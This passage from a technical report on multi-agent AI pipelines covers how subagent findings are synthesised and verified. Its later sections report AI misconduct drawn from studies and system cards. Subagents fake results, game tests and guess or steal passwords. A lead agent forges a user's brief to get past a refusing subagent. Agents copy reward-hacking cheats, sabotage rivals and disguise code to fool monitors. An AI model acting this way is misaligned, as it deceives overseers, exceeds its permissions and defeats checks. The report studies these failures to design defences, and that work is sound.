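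When the same model ran all five agents, 63% of text-only claims still had the same meaning at the end, compared with 97% of claims with provenance. In a chain of five different models, the figures were 31% and 96%. The text-only agents in the mixed chain also added material, and on average 59% of the statements in their final summaries had no support in the original claim or the evidence, compared with 3% with provenance.

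The improvement is large, but some of it may come from the format. Agents with provenance returned the claim in its own labelled field, which probably encouraged them to copy it, and Cao and Dou didn't test the parts of their method separately. The models were small, and each agent handled only one claim, so it never had to choose between claims or combine them. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether provenance prevents synthesis loss. Provenance also didn't make the claims any truer, although readers could see which ones lacked support.

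Citing a source for each sentence isn't enough if the sources conflict. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) argues that provenance should link every key claim to specific evidence and make contradictions visible. For contract 18, that means showing both exit fees and where each came from. These links are hard to maintain through a long run because agents paraphrase and combine evidence many times before it reaches the final text. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of the field, considers the problem of reliable provenance for individual claims in long runs unsolved.

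Experimental evidence directly supports giving the synthesizer access to the full records, at least for duplicate work. Lee and colleagues compared AggAgent with two other synthesizers, one given only the eight final answers and one given a summary of each run. The table gives each synthesizer's average score over six benchmarks.

| Model | Final answers only | Summaries of the runs | Searchable full records |
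|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 42.6 | 41.2 | 47.9 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 52.8 | 51.7 | 55.8 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 54.9 | 53.9 | 57.3 |

The summaries helped with short factual questions but did badly on long research answers, where they lost useful detail. They also added 41% to the cost of the eight runs, because a model had to read every record in full to write them. AggAgent added 5.7% because it searched the records and read only the parts it needed. Hiding the agents' private reasoning from AggAgent lowered its average score by at most 2.8 points, so the method should also work in products that record only tool calls and results.

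A better synthesizer should help with the evidence that AggAgent found but misread. In *The Majority is not always right* (2025), a very small model solved 35% of the problems from a mathematics competition on its own, and a version trained to combine several attempts solved 50%. Lee and colleagues generally got better results when they used the weaker model for the eight runs and a stronger one only to merge the results. Using a stronger synthesizer could be an inexpensive improvement for the contract run, which has eight subagents but only one synthesizer.

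## Verification stages and where to put them

Even a good synthesizer drops or distorts some findings, so many systems add a verifier. It could read the lead agent's plan, each subagent's report, the merged summary, or the summary alongside the director's original request. People who posted tasks on Mechanical Turk faced this choice long before lead agents did, and one of their solutions is still a useful starting point.

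### Find-Fix-Verify

*Soylent* (2010), by Bernstein, Little and colleagues, described a Microsoft Word add-in that sent passages of a document to crowd workers. Its Shortn tool cut wordy text, Crowdproof corrected spelling, grammar and style, and the Human Macro passed on any request the user typed, such as changing a passage to the present tense. After working with 8,809 people on 2,256 tasks, the researchers estimated that about 30% of the results from open-ended tasks were poor.

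Workers varied widely in how much effort they made. "Lazy Turkers" did the minimum needed to get paid. One of them, asked to proofread a school essay full of mistakes, inserted a single character. "Eager Beavers" did more than they were asked. One of them, asked to reword a phrase, put ten alternatives in a row into the sentence, which made it ungrammatical. Workers also added errors, such as changing the title of the novel *Of Mice and Men* to *Of Mice*.

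Find-Fix-Verify limits how much any one worker can do, or avoid doing. In Shortn it works like this:

1. **Find:** Ten workers mark places in a paragraph that could be shorter. The software keeps a place if at least 20% of them agree on it.
2. **Fix:** Five workers rewrite each place. They can see the whole paragraph but can edit only the marked text.
3. **Verify:** Five workers who took no part in the Fix stage look at the rewrites and pick out those with language problems and those that change the meaning. A majority vote removes a rewrite.

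Workers in the Fix stage edit only the text picked out in the Find stage, so lazy workers can't go straight to the easiest mistake and eager ones can spoil only a few words. The software can also group edits that address the same problem and offer them to the user as alternatives.

### Errors that survived verification

In a test on five documents, Shortn cut the text to between 78% and 90% of its original length, at an average cost of $1.41 per paragraph. Of the 126 rewrites workers suggested, 37 were ungrammatical. The Verify stage removed 19 of those 37, along with 15 of the 89 good ones, which lowered the ungrammatical share from 29% to about 20%. Some of the mistaken removals may come from the instructions, which told every voter to pick at least one rewrite with a language problem, even if there were none. Word's grammar checker, which works differently, caught only 13 of the 37 errors,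 but five of those were errors the voters had missed, so together they caught 24.

Crowdproof's voters chose the best correction instead of removing bad ones, and this worked better. Workers marked places containing 33 of the 49 errors in the five test documents, and Crowdproof fixed 29 of those 33, even though 45% of the suggested corrections were ungrammatical. Voting for the best version requires only one good candidate. The bigger loss came in the Find stage, which missed 16 errors that no later stage looked for.

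The Human Macro didn't use the pattern, and about 29% of its results contained a mistake. Typical failures came from requests with two requirements. For example, when users asked for a picture and proof that its licence allowed reuse, some workers only found a picture.

One of Shortn's failures is especially relevant to parallel subagents. A technical sentence described two items in the same form, each with a main phrase and an explanation in brackets. One worker cut the bracketed text from one item and another cut the main phrase from the other, so the two no longer matched. Each cut was reasonable alone, and voters judged alternatives for only one place at a time. Kittur (2015) notes in a foreword to a reprint of the Soylent paper that quality can suffer when a change affects a large area or several related ones.

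### From crowds to language models

Researchers soon began building similar workflows from language models. In *AI Chains* (2021), Wu, Terry and Cai linked several calls to a model so that each step's output became the next step's input, and users could inspect and edit the text in between. In *Designing LLM Chains by Adapting Techniques from Crowdsourcing Workflows* (2023), Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues drew on crowdsourcing research to adapt crowd workflows to models for three tasks, including shortening text.

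The adaptation didn't always work. In *LLMs as Workers in Human-Computational Algorithms?* (2023), Wu, Zhu and colleagues found that models could replicate some of what crowd workers did in these pipelines. Success depended on the skills each subtask needed and on how well the person building the pipeline understood the models.

The 30% figure describes people doing small paid jobs in 2010, so it can't predict how often current models fail. The reasons for the three stages apply better to agents. An agent that stops after 35 of 50 items has much the same effect as a Lazy Turker, and a separate list of places to work on makes the gap visible. The rule that workers can't vote on their own rewrites also makes sense for agents.

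*A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (Shafique, Miller and Heymann, 2026) describes a workflow with several kinds of check, in which Claude Code rewrote ten standard Linux programs from their manuals. Before any code existed, an agent turned each manual into a checklist of required behaviours and a set of tests. A critic subagent then compared the design with the manual and the checklist, and a person settled questions that the manual left open. Subagents could write the code for independent checklist items in parallel, and coding ended only when all the tests passed.

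### Four positions for a check

What a verifier can find depends on what it reads and what it compares that with. The table shows this for the contract run.

| Position | What the verifier compares | A fault it would catch | A fault it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | The plan and briefs with the director's request | No brief asks about minimum purchases | Contract 31 lifts the cap in contract 7 |
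| Each report | One report with its five contracts | The report on contract 15 gives an exit fee that doesn't exist | Contract 31 lifts the cap in contract 7 |
| Merged output | The summary with all eight reports | The unlimited liability in contract 27 is missing | The false exit fee, copied correctly from the report |
| Output against the request | The summary with the director's own words | The total includes contracts of a subsidiary that the company has sold | A wrong amount in the right format |

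A plan check takes the least effort because the plan is short and no subagent has started work, but it can't reveal links between contracts that nobody has read yet.

A verifier that checks a single report can compare every figure with the clause it came from, so this stage is the natural place to catch misreadings, as well as guesses such as the claim that contract 36 renews automatically. But the reports on contracts 7 and 31 would both pass, because both are correct.

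Only a verifier that reads several reports together can catch the override, and only if the reports contain enough detail to show that the two contracts involve the same supplier. It can also look for findings that the synthesizer dropped. To check the reports' figures, it would also need the contracts, which would give it much more to read.

The check against the request has to use the director's original words. When GPT-5 told its subagent to look up a song instead of a novel, the answer matched the brief, so a verifier that checked it only against the brief would have approved it. Comparing the answer with the user's question could have revealed the switch. The same kind of check would also have caught the picture without proof of its licence. It does little for accuracy, because an answer can address the director's question and still give a false exit fee.

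### Critics in a commercial system

The best available figures on using critics at several stages come from a company that sells such a system. In *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals*, Vijayaraghavan, Jayachandran and colleagues (2026) analyse 522 sessions in which their employer's agents did financial analysis for customers. A planner lists the criteria the result must meet, and the user approves the plan. Agents then write and run code, while critics running on other companies' models can reject the work and have it redone. One critic reviews code, another reviews charts, and a third compares the finished output with what the user wanted.

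| What happened | Sessions |
|---|---|
| The work passed at the first attempt | 130 |
| The code critic had it redone, and the user didn't reject the result | 337 |
| The chart critic had it redone, and the user didn't reject the result | 7 |
| The output critic had it redone, and the user didn't reject the result | 7 |
| The user rejected the result | 41 |

The paper gives a success rate of 92.1%, which is the share of sessions that users didn't reject. A session therefore counts as a success even if the user overlooked a wrong total. The figures also don't distinguish false alarms, where a critic rejected correct code and an agent rewrote it, from sessions in which the critic caught a real error. The researchers acknowledge that they couldn't measure how often false alarms happened.

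The output critic resolved only 7 of the 48 sessions that reached it. This is weak evidence against checking finished work, because the other critics had already failed to resolve those sessions, so their problems were probably harder to find. The 41 rejected results often involved something the critics couldn't know, such as what the user had meant by an ambiguous request or which style of chart the user preferred. Another critic reading the same material would be unlikely to help much with these, but asking the user before the work starts might help.

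One session closely resembles the contract run. The system had to match nine invoices from three vendors with a company's expense records, and it extracted the invoice data in three parallel steps, one per vendor. The code critic found that one of the resulting tables lacked invoice numbers, another lacked dates and the third lacked totals. The steps needed four, two and two attempts respectively. If the system had merged the incomplete tables, the matching step would have run without an error and produced a plausible result. Checking each table before the merge made the cause easy to find, because each check showed which step had left out which field.

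In repeated trials of an invoice-matching task, the system was right 18 times out of 20, while a single agent was right 6 times out of 10. With so few trials, chance could explain the difference. The critics also added to costs. In the 392 sessions that needed rework, the repeat attempts accounted for 38.6% of what customers paid.

### Changes made after the check

A verifier's approval applies only to the version of the text it checked. Suppose a verifier confirms a subagent's report that contract 9 caps penalties at $20,000 unless the company pays more than 60 days late. If the synthesizer then drops the condition, the director gets a sentence that no verifier has checked, even though every subagent's report passed verification.

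Shortn had this weakness. Workers voted on rewrites of separate parts of a paragraph. A program then chose a combination of those rewrites to reach the length the user wanted, and nobody voted on the combined paragraph.

Fu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Agents Help?*, found an example in ChatEval, a system in which three agents with different roles discuss a question for two rounds and a fourth then produces the final answer. One question was how many pieces of fruit remained from 3 apples, 5 bananas and 6 oranges after somebody ate 2. The first agent and the last one to speak both gave the correct answer, 12, but the system's final answer was 10. No check on the discussion would have caught the error, because the fourth agent introduced it afterwards.

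The simplest remedy is to repeat the check on the final version. A program can do this quickly, but a model or a person may need a long time to reread the whole text. A system can save effort by recording the exact text the verifier approved and checking again only where it has changed. This covers the changed sentences, but a change can also make a sentence elsewhere false. For example, if the synthesizer corrects the cap in contract 7, it also has to correct the total.

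Repairs made in response to a verifier need checking too. In one system for translating physics proofs into computer code, an automated reviewer comments on each proposed change and another agent revises it. The revision doesn't trigger a fresh review, since that could create an endless loop. The process stops when no comments remain open or after five rounds. An agent could therefore resolve every comment and introduce a new fault in the last revision. As another safeguard, the system also tests the merged project as a whole.

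### Machine-checking the merged whole

*Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (Lu, Tjoa and Cirac, 2026) describes a system whose agents translated a theorem and its proof into the proof-checking language Lean. The theorem states when two sets of matrices describe the same family of quantum states. The lead agent typically started three to five subagents at once, gave each its own files, merged their changes and then ran a full build, in which Lean checks the combined project.

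The full build finds conflicts that checks on separate parts can miss. If one subagent changes a definition and another writes a proof that relies on the old version, both may pass alone, but the proof won't compile once they are merged. The build covers the project in its current state, regardless of who made the last change or whether a reviewer read it. The core of the finished project has about 62,000 lines of code and no unproved steps.

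Lean can't check whether the agents have proved the theorem people wanted. Early on, the agents added an assumption that made the proof easier but ruled out most of the cases the theorem is supposed to cover. The result was correct but much too narrow, and many later steps depended on it.

In another case, they assumed that a certain factor settled to a nonzero value as a chain of particles grew longer. For two components with weights +1 and −1, the factor for a chain of length *N* is 1 + (−1)ᴺ, which is 2 when *N* is even and 0 when *N* is odd, so it never settles. The proof was valid only for cases where the factor does settle.

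People found such problems by reading a blueprint, a 150-page account of the definitions, theorems and proofs in ordinary mathematical language. They reviewed it six times with help from separate review agents, and each round turned up 10 to 30 issues. The blueprint could also mislead them, because in some places the Lean code was correct but the blueprint no longer matched it after many edits. The researchers added a program that checks whether each entry links to existing code, and an automated reviewer that checks whether the entry and the code mean the same thing.

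As with the Navier–Stokes proof, people could let Lean check the long proofs and concentrate on the much shorter statements. The agents' recorded model use cost $20,206 for the whole library, which includes much more than this theorem.

Most software has no such proof, so a test suite has to do a similar job. Shafique and colleagues required their programs to pass every test derived from the manuals, then fed them large amounts of random input. The programs were usually at least as reliable as the versions written by people, and often more so. Some still failed, though, and endless loops were more common than in the human-written versions. Tests based on a manual can easily miss inputs that the manual never mentions. The study didn't try the workflow without its critic or its tests, so it can't show how much either contributed.

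A program can check only parts of a summary of liabilities. It can add up the amounts and compare the result with the stated total, confirm that all 40 contracts appear, and search each contract for the exact words the summary quotes from it. These checks take seconds, so the system can run them on the final text after every edit. They would catch a summary of 35 contracts under a heading that gives the number as 40, but not an accurate quotation that means something else in context.

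### Verifiers that see too little

A verifier that receives only a report can judge whether the report is clear, consistent and in the right format, but often can't tell whether it is true.

Fu and colleagues found an example in the records of a Claude Code team running on GPT-4.1, with a planner, a solver, a verifier and a writer. The team was asked how many non-native crocodiles people had found in Florida from 2000 to 2020. The verifier received the answer 11 and a sentence attributing it to a government database. It confirmed that 11 was a whole number and that the explanation was consistent, then passed the answer on. The answer was correct, but these checks would have given the verifier just as much reason to approve 12.

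Another task, as the paper quotes it, asked for the sum of two paintings' years. The solver answered 23, and the verifier confirmed it. This answer looked wrong even without the source, because the years of two paintings in a museum should add up to thousands. In the four records that showed the team's messages in detail, the verifier never sent any work back.

A larger test in the same study provides weaker evidence. It compared six multi-agent systems with a single agent on 3,302 questions, all running on GPT-4.1. Five of the six did worse than the single agent. In one of those five, a version of AutoGen, a main agent answers and a critic comments, for up to five rounds. The critic has no tools and doesn't directly receive the full record of the main agent's tool use. The table shows the percentage of questions each arrangement got right.

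| Test | Single agent | Main agent with critic |
|---|---|---|
| All ten benchmarks | 76.7 | 67.9 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 67.7 | 41.1 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 85.0 | 61.1 |
| MBPP (programming) | 68.5 | 73.8 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 63.1 | 67.6 |

A critic without tools can check whether an answer follows the instructions, but it can't run a calculation. This limitation would fit the results for MATH and IFEval, but it wouldn't explain why results on the two programming tests went in opposite directions. The version with a critic also used only about half as many tokens as the single agent, and Fu and colleagues didn't test it without the critic, so the overall drop can't be attributed to the critic alone.

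A verifier may also share the worker's blind spots. Vijayaraghavan and colleagues took five runs in which a single agent had matched the invoices correctly and told it to verify its work. In three, it changed the right answer to a wrong one. Using a different model for the verifier may help, but different models also share many errors, and the paper doesn't test how much its own mix of models contributes. A verifier for the contract run could instead read the relevant contract and record the exit fee before it sees the subagent's answer, so that it at least has its own evidence to compare.

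### The cost of false alarms

A verifier can make results worse overall even if it is more likely to correct a wrong answer than to spoil a right one. In one run on school mathematics problems, Fu and colleagues compared the first answer in ChatEval's discussion with the system's final answer.

| First answer | Number | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 350 | 314 | 36 |
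| Wrong | 21 | 6 | 15 |

The discussion and the final step lowered accuracy from 94% to 86%. They corrected 29% of the wrong answers and spoiled only 10% of the right ones, but far more answers were right to begin with.

In the contract example, checking 40 contracts for four types of liability gives 160 findings. If 2% are wrong, about 3 are wrong and 157 are right. A verifier as accurate as Shortn's voters, who caught about half of the bad rewrites and rejected 17% of the good ones, would flag one or two of the wrong findings and about 26 of the right ones. Current models may do much better, but with any given verifier, the share of flags that are mistaken rises as the subagents make fewer errors.

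Shortn could discard a doubtful rewrite because the user still had the original sentence. But if a synthesizer discarded 26 correct findings about contracts, the company could overlook real liabilities. A flag should prompt someone to recheck the clause, and the finding should stay in the summary, marked as disputed, until they have done so.

### A judge that counted reported errors

Some verifiers fail because they are instructed to check the wrong thing. In June 2026, Carson Rodrigues reported that agents made more false statements when they could read each other's work, and called the effect contamination. Rodrigues later withdrew the claim after examining saved outputs from a later version of the experiment. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (Rodrigues, 2026) explains what went wrong.

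In the later version, three agents planned a trip together, but the booking agent's instructions named the wrong destination. In one condition the agents exchanged no messages, and in another each received everything the others wrote. A judge model compared their outputs with six facts about the trip and flagged every statement that didn't fit. The share of facts it flagged rose from 29% without messages to 55% with them.

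But an agent might write that the booking record lists Lisbon while the task says Barcelona. The judge flagged such sentences because they contain the wrong destination, even though the agent had found the discrepancy and reported it, as instructed. Rodrigues had three other models relabel the outputs, this time separating what an agent stated as its own view from what it attributed to someone else.

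| How the wrong value appeared | No messages | All outputs shared |
|---|---|---|
| As the agent's own statement | 12.5% | 10.4% |
| Only as another source's claim | 14.8% | 36.9% |
| Either | 27.3% | 47.3% |

Nearly all of the increase came from agents reporting the error. Of 50 outputs from the booking agent's two teammates, 49 gave the wrong destination only as another source's claim, and one gave the right destination. When Rodrigues scored the new judges' labels by the old rule, they showed a similar increase of 20 percentage points, so the new judges weren't simply more capable than the old one.

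No person has checked these labels yet. In later trials with two Claude models as judges, agents' own false statements fell by 5 points when both judges had to agree and rose by 1.6 points when either was enough. Some errors may therefore have spread between agents, though far fewer than the original judge's labels suggested.

A judge like this could cause the synthesizer to remove accurate information in the contract run. A careful summary would give both exit fees for contract 18, $40,000 in the contract and $90,000 in the amendment. If the verifier's reference figure is $90,000, it would flag the $40,000 as an error. A synthesizer that kept editing until nothing was flagged would then delete the $40,000, which is the director's only sign that the two documents conflict. To avoid this, the verifier's instructions should tell it to label amounts the summary presents as correct separately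 from amounts the summary attributes to a particular document.

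## Misbehaviour by subagents and how it reaches the result

A verifier can find that an exit fee in the summary is wrong, but it often can't tell whether the subagent misread the clause or never opened the contract. The difference affects how much to trust the rest of the report. A subagent that misread one clause may well have read the others correctly, but one that made up a figure to finish its part may have made up several.

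A subagent misbehaves if it breaks a limit it was given or reports something its own record contradicts. This definition leaves out intent, which an overseer can't observe. An honest error is a mistake a subagent makes while following its brief. The table gives examples of misbehaviour from the contract run, each paired with an honest error that could lead to the same summary.

| Misbehaviour | In the contract run | Honest error with the same result |
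|---|---|---|
| Faking a result | A subagent reports no exit fee in contract 12 without opening it. | It reads contract 12 and overlooks the fee. |
| Gaming a test | A program accepts an amount only if the report quotes a sentence containing it. The subagent can't find the right clause in contract 23, so it quotes an unrelated sentence with a number in it. | It mistakes the unrelated sentence for the right clause. |
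| Exceeding permissions | Contract 29 needs a password, and the subagent uses one it found in somebody's email. | It opens a folder that it wrongly believes is part of its batch. |
| Hiding a failure | Half of contract 38 doesn't load, and the subagent reports on the rest as if it were the whole contract. | It doesn't notice that pages are missing. |

### Why the summary doesn't show it

A subagent's report lists findings but omits most of the steps behind them, so "no exit fee in contract 12" looks the same whether the subagent read the contract or skipped it. The synthesizer then repeats the claim as its own, perhaps as "contracts 11, 12 and 14 have no exit fee", combining the invented finding with two real ones. Use of the stolen password is even harder to detect, because the figure it led to is correct and passes every accuracy check. No agent is responsible for the whole summary, since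 the subagent saw only five contracts and the synthesizer passed on what it received. Dividing a harmful job can also keep agents from recognising it, because each part may look harmless alone.

Asking a subagent what it did may not reveal misbehaviour. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulated research task run by the outside evaluator Apollo Research. Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. When questioned afterwards, Astra sometimes repeated the false claim or withheld a correction. Apollo doesn't treat Astra's low rate as strong evidence of good behaviour, because the model's reasoning often mentioned that it was being tested.

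Comparing the report with the record is more reliable. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are one model with different safeguards, describes a classifier that does this for training runs. It flags a run only if the model's final account of its work clearly contradicts what it did. On a shared set of tasks, it flagged 0.59% of runs by Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.18% by Mythos 5.1. If subagents misreported independently at the lower rate, there would be a 1.4% chance that at least one of the eight contract reports was false in this way, and an 83% chance of at least one such report in a run with 1,000 subagents. The rate may be different in ordinary work, and the classifier does not flag subtler misreports.

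A company that runs its subagents on an older model to save money may get more false reports. On coding tasks that OpenAI chose because they tend to elicit misleading behaviour, Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as Astra.

Agents often overstep when something blocks their part of the work. In one of OpenAI's tests, agents met a barrier they should have respected, such as an access-denied error. Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. Anthropic gave its models tasks that began at a login screen but gave them no password. Every model tried to guess the password in every run. Some training tasks had accidentally rewarded guessing, and Anthropic removed them from future training. A brief for the contract run could make this behaviour less likely by telling subagents to list any contract they can't open as unread.

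### A lead agent that gave false orders

Misbehaviour can also start with the lead agent. In one case from Anthropic's internal use, a user told Fable 5.1 to "post" a review of some code. The subagent that received the job refused because the order came from another agent, not the user. Fable 5.1 then started a new subagent with a brief written as if by the user. In it, Fable 5.1 falsely claimed that the user had written the review comments personally, and added that the user didn't want to be asked again. Auto mode, a safeguard that can block an agent's actions, stopped the command.

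If the new subagent had posted the review, it could have truthfully reported that it had followed its instructions. A verifier comparing the report with the brief would have found nothing wrong. The verifier would have needed the user's own messages to detect the problem.

Anthropic found that Fable 5.1 worked around safety classifiers in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses, sometimes by overstating what a user wanted. Anthropic thinks the model may distort users' intent slightly more often than Claude Mythos 5 when briefing subagents, although changes to safeguards and to subagents' instructions could explain the difference. Even more rarely, Fable 5.1 planned to start agents with their permission checks turned off.

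OpenAI found a similar problem when it replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks with Astra in a simulation. In one task, a user wanted an hourly helper agent to fix failing code checks and merge the fixes. Astra gave the helper every available permission in the connected chat, source-control and task systems, and turned off approval for individual actions. A monitor flagged 34 of Astra's runs as seriously misaligned, compared with 73 of Sol's.

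These figures are weak evidence of how often lead agents misreport their subagents' work. Anthropic acknowledges that its automated behaviour tests cover multi-agent scenarios relatively thinly. Its rates for Fable 5.1 may also be out of date, since *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced an upgraded model in November.

### Protection from narrow jobs and separate agents

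The refused code review is also an argument for splitting work, because if Fable 5.1 had done the whole job itself, no other agent could have refused. A subagent with a narrow brief can also be given narrow permissions. One that reads contracts 11 to 15 doesn't need to send email, edit files or open the other 35 contracts. If it misbehaves, it can spoil the findings on five contracts, while an agent with the director's full access could do far more damage.

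Separate agents can also check one another. A verifier that had no part in reading contract 38 has no failure of its own to hide, so it may be more willing to report the missing pages. It might still be lenient towards models from its own family. Mythos 5.1 graded records of agents' work slightly more generously when Anthropic told it that Claude had produced them, so it makes sense not to tell a verifier which model it is checking.

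A lead agent with enough authority can undo these protections by replacing a subagent that refuses or by granting extra permissions. The company should therefore set permissions in software that the lead agent can't change, and send a subagent's refusal to a person.

### How one cheat spread through teams

Agents that can see each other's work can pick up bad habits from it. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied this for reward hacking, which means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Vaid fixed the design and analysis of all 17 experiments in advance. The experiments involved 20,111 agents, counting an agent again for each round it worked. Most of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Luna.

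Each agent received a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed. The instructions told agents not to bypass the tests or write code for particular test inputs, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass, for example by writing code that returned the expected wrong answer.

In Vaid's experiments, 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. Vaid also put agents in teams of 4 and 16, with a shared record that showed each teammate's code from the previous round and labelled it accepted or rejected. In the first round, when the record was empty, 33% cheated. Vaid traced the increase to a sentence in the team instructions saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When lone agents received that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. When team members with an empty record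 did not receive it, 4 of 68 cheated.

Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. This comparison may exaggerate the effect, because the agents' own behaviour determined which teams had a cheat in the record, and some problems may have been easier to cheat on. In a later experiment, Vaid controlled how many accepted cheats the record contained. The table shows the share of agents that cheated in that experiment.

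| Model | No accepted cheat | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. When it could see a cheat that had been accepted, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, so the choice of model can matter more than the record. Vaid cautions that the ranking of models may depend on the setting, because another study found that Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

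### Why rejecting the cheat did little

When the record labelled the same cheat as rejected, most agents still copied it. When Vaid left the accepted label in place but added that an audit had reversed the decision and penalised the agent, copying fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record, 59 (34%) cheated. For that experiment, Vaid doesn't report a comparison group that saw no cheat, so some of the 59 might have cheated anyway.

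Agents seem to treat an "accepted" label as permission, and they often cited it in their reasoning. But even a rejected entry shows them code that passes the faulty test, which no honest solution can pass. Deleting rejected cheats from the shared record might therefore work better than labelling them, though Vaid hasn't tested this. If a verifier returns rejected work to a folder every subagent can read, other subagents may pick up the cheating method from it.

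Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the previous round's code from six neighbours, with no labels. Vaid planted one agent that always cheated and 64 that always submitted honest code. The share of other agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. When the planted honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, only 12% were cheating after three rounds.

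Cheating didn't always carry over to new work. None of the agents in the networks cheated when they moved on to a second problem. In a separate experiment, agents solved a second problem in the same conversation as the first, with an empty record. Of those that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on the new problem, compared with 32% of those that hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. A lead agent that suspects a subagent of cheating should probably give the next part to a new subagent.

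### What isolation prevents

In these experiments, cheating spread mainly through a shared record that agents could copy from. Subagents that can't see one another have no such record, but they can still cheat independently. If eight isolated subagents each cheated 7% of the time, as Vaid's lone agents did, at least one would cheat in 44% of runs. Every task in that experiment had a test that honest work couldn't pass, so the rate for ordinary jobs should be lower. But a lead agent can raise it by telling all eight subagents that it will accept any report that passes an automatic check, which could tempt all of them to cheat even though none has seen another do it.

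A shared store of finished work can spread cheating even if agents never exchange messages. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a Google DeepMind experiment with agents proving theorems in Lean. One agent found that it could redefine the symbols in a theorem, which turned an unproved conjecture into a trivial statement while leaving its text unchanged. The system automatically added every accepted proof to a shared library, so agents searching the library for good techniques found fraudulent ones. According to the technology site tbreak, the agents had genuinely solved 37 problems before this, then "solved" the remaining 34 in 27 minutes. About 24% of the agents objected by auditing proofs, warning others or filing complaints, but they had no tools to stop the cheating.

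Outside controlled experiments, it is harder to tell how much agents influence one another. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses an incident in which misbehaviour seems to have spread through a message board. The agents probably wouldn't have found the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so the posts may mostly have encouraged agents that were misbehaving anyway.

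Isolation also has to be enforced technically, because agents may look for each other. OpenAI found that Sol speculated about other agents and the possibility of contacting them in 43% of a sample of runs on very difficult security tasks, compared with under 4% for Astra. In another test, agents could reach a simulated message board containing instructions such as to disclose private information. Sol followed those instructions in 52% of runs, and Astra never did. OpenAI has also seen agents working for the same user in Codex communicate with each other, which these tests don't measure.

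### Copied answers among crowd workers

Crowdsourcing has similar problems with workers who answer at random to get paid, copy answers, or collude. Random answers are fairly easy to detect if several people answer the same questions. On yes-or-no questions, a worker who guesses will agree with each of the others about half the time. Dawid and Skene's method will then estimate that worker's accuracy at close to 50% and give their answers almost no weight.

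Copying is much harder to find this way, because the method gives high accuracy ratings to workers who share answers, just as it does to agents that share errors. Requesters can hide answers until everyone has submitted, but workers can still coordinate elsewhere.

Agents can coordinate without pay as a motive, and even without a private channel. Anthropic had between three and eight agents sell the same product, each aiming to maximise its own profit. With a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When the researchers removed every direct channel, the agents still matched prices to the penny by watching a public list.

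### Three agents with incompatible goals

Keeping agents unaware of each other is dangerous if they share a workspace. In another Anthropic experiment, three copies of the same model worked on one server, where each had to rewrite a Python program in a different language. At first, none of them knew about the others or their conflicting instructions. The researchers ran 120 trials with each model and watched the agents for four hours.

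All the models quickly assumed that the other agents were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled each other's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down rival programs, and disguised their own code as another agent's. One Opus 4.6 agent planned to have its Rust program identify itself as the TypeScript version in a status check, so that a rival's monitoring script would leave it alone. An overseer relying on that check would also have been misled about which language the program was written in.

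With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended when one agent forced the others out or never settled. Runs with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models mostly settled within two hours. But more capable models weren't always gentler. In some runs, a Mythos agent locked the others out, then undid this and agreed to a truce.

In many of the successful runs, agents apologised, removed their malicious code and asked for a person to step in. But a truce could leave users without what they had asked for. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents held a contest over which language performed best, and the losers abandoned their instructions. In one, the Rust agent looked for measures that would seem neutral but probably favour Rust. A merged report saying that the agents chose Rust after performance tests would be true but would omit the two abandoned instructions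 and the self-interested choice of tests.

Two lead agents working for different users on the same server could easily cause such a conflict. Separate copies of the program would have prevented the sabotage, but somebody would still have had to choose a language. If agents have to share a server, each brief should list who else is working there and what they are doing.

### The price of keeping agents apart

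Agents that can't communicate may compete for resources without meaning to. In an Anthropic experiment, agents shared a limited system for running jobs and had no other way to coordinate, so they flooded it with requests. One run produced 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs. Isolated agents also can't build on each other's discoveries. In the search for security flaws, the agents with a shared forum built their own tools and learned to specialise in particular kinds of flaw.

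An isolated subagent can't warn the others, either. In one of Vaid's team experiments, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. One warning in the team chat reduced that to 12, and two warnings to 2. The timing of the warning also mattered. In another experiment, 20% of agents cheated after a warning if the cheat was still unlabelled in the record, but 82% did if it was already labelled as accepted.

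Isolating the subagents does little harm in the contract run, because reading a contract rarely depends on how another subagent works. Subagents can report a missing page or a faulty check to the lead agent, which can warn the others without sending them anyone's work. Programmers who share code need to see more of each other's work. Vaid suggests that a system should label code as accepted only after it passes tests the agents can't see, and should deliver any warning before then.

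## Tracing a bad result to its cause

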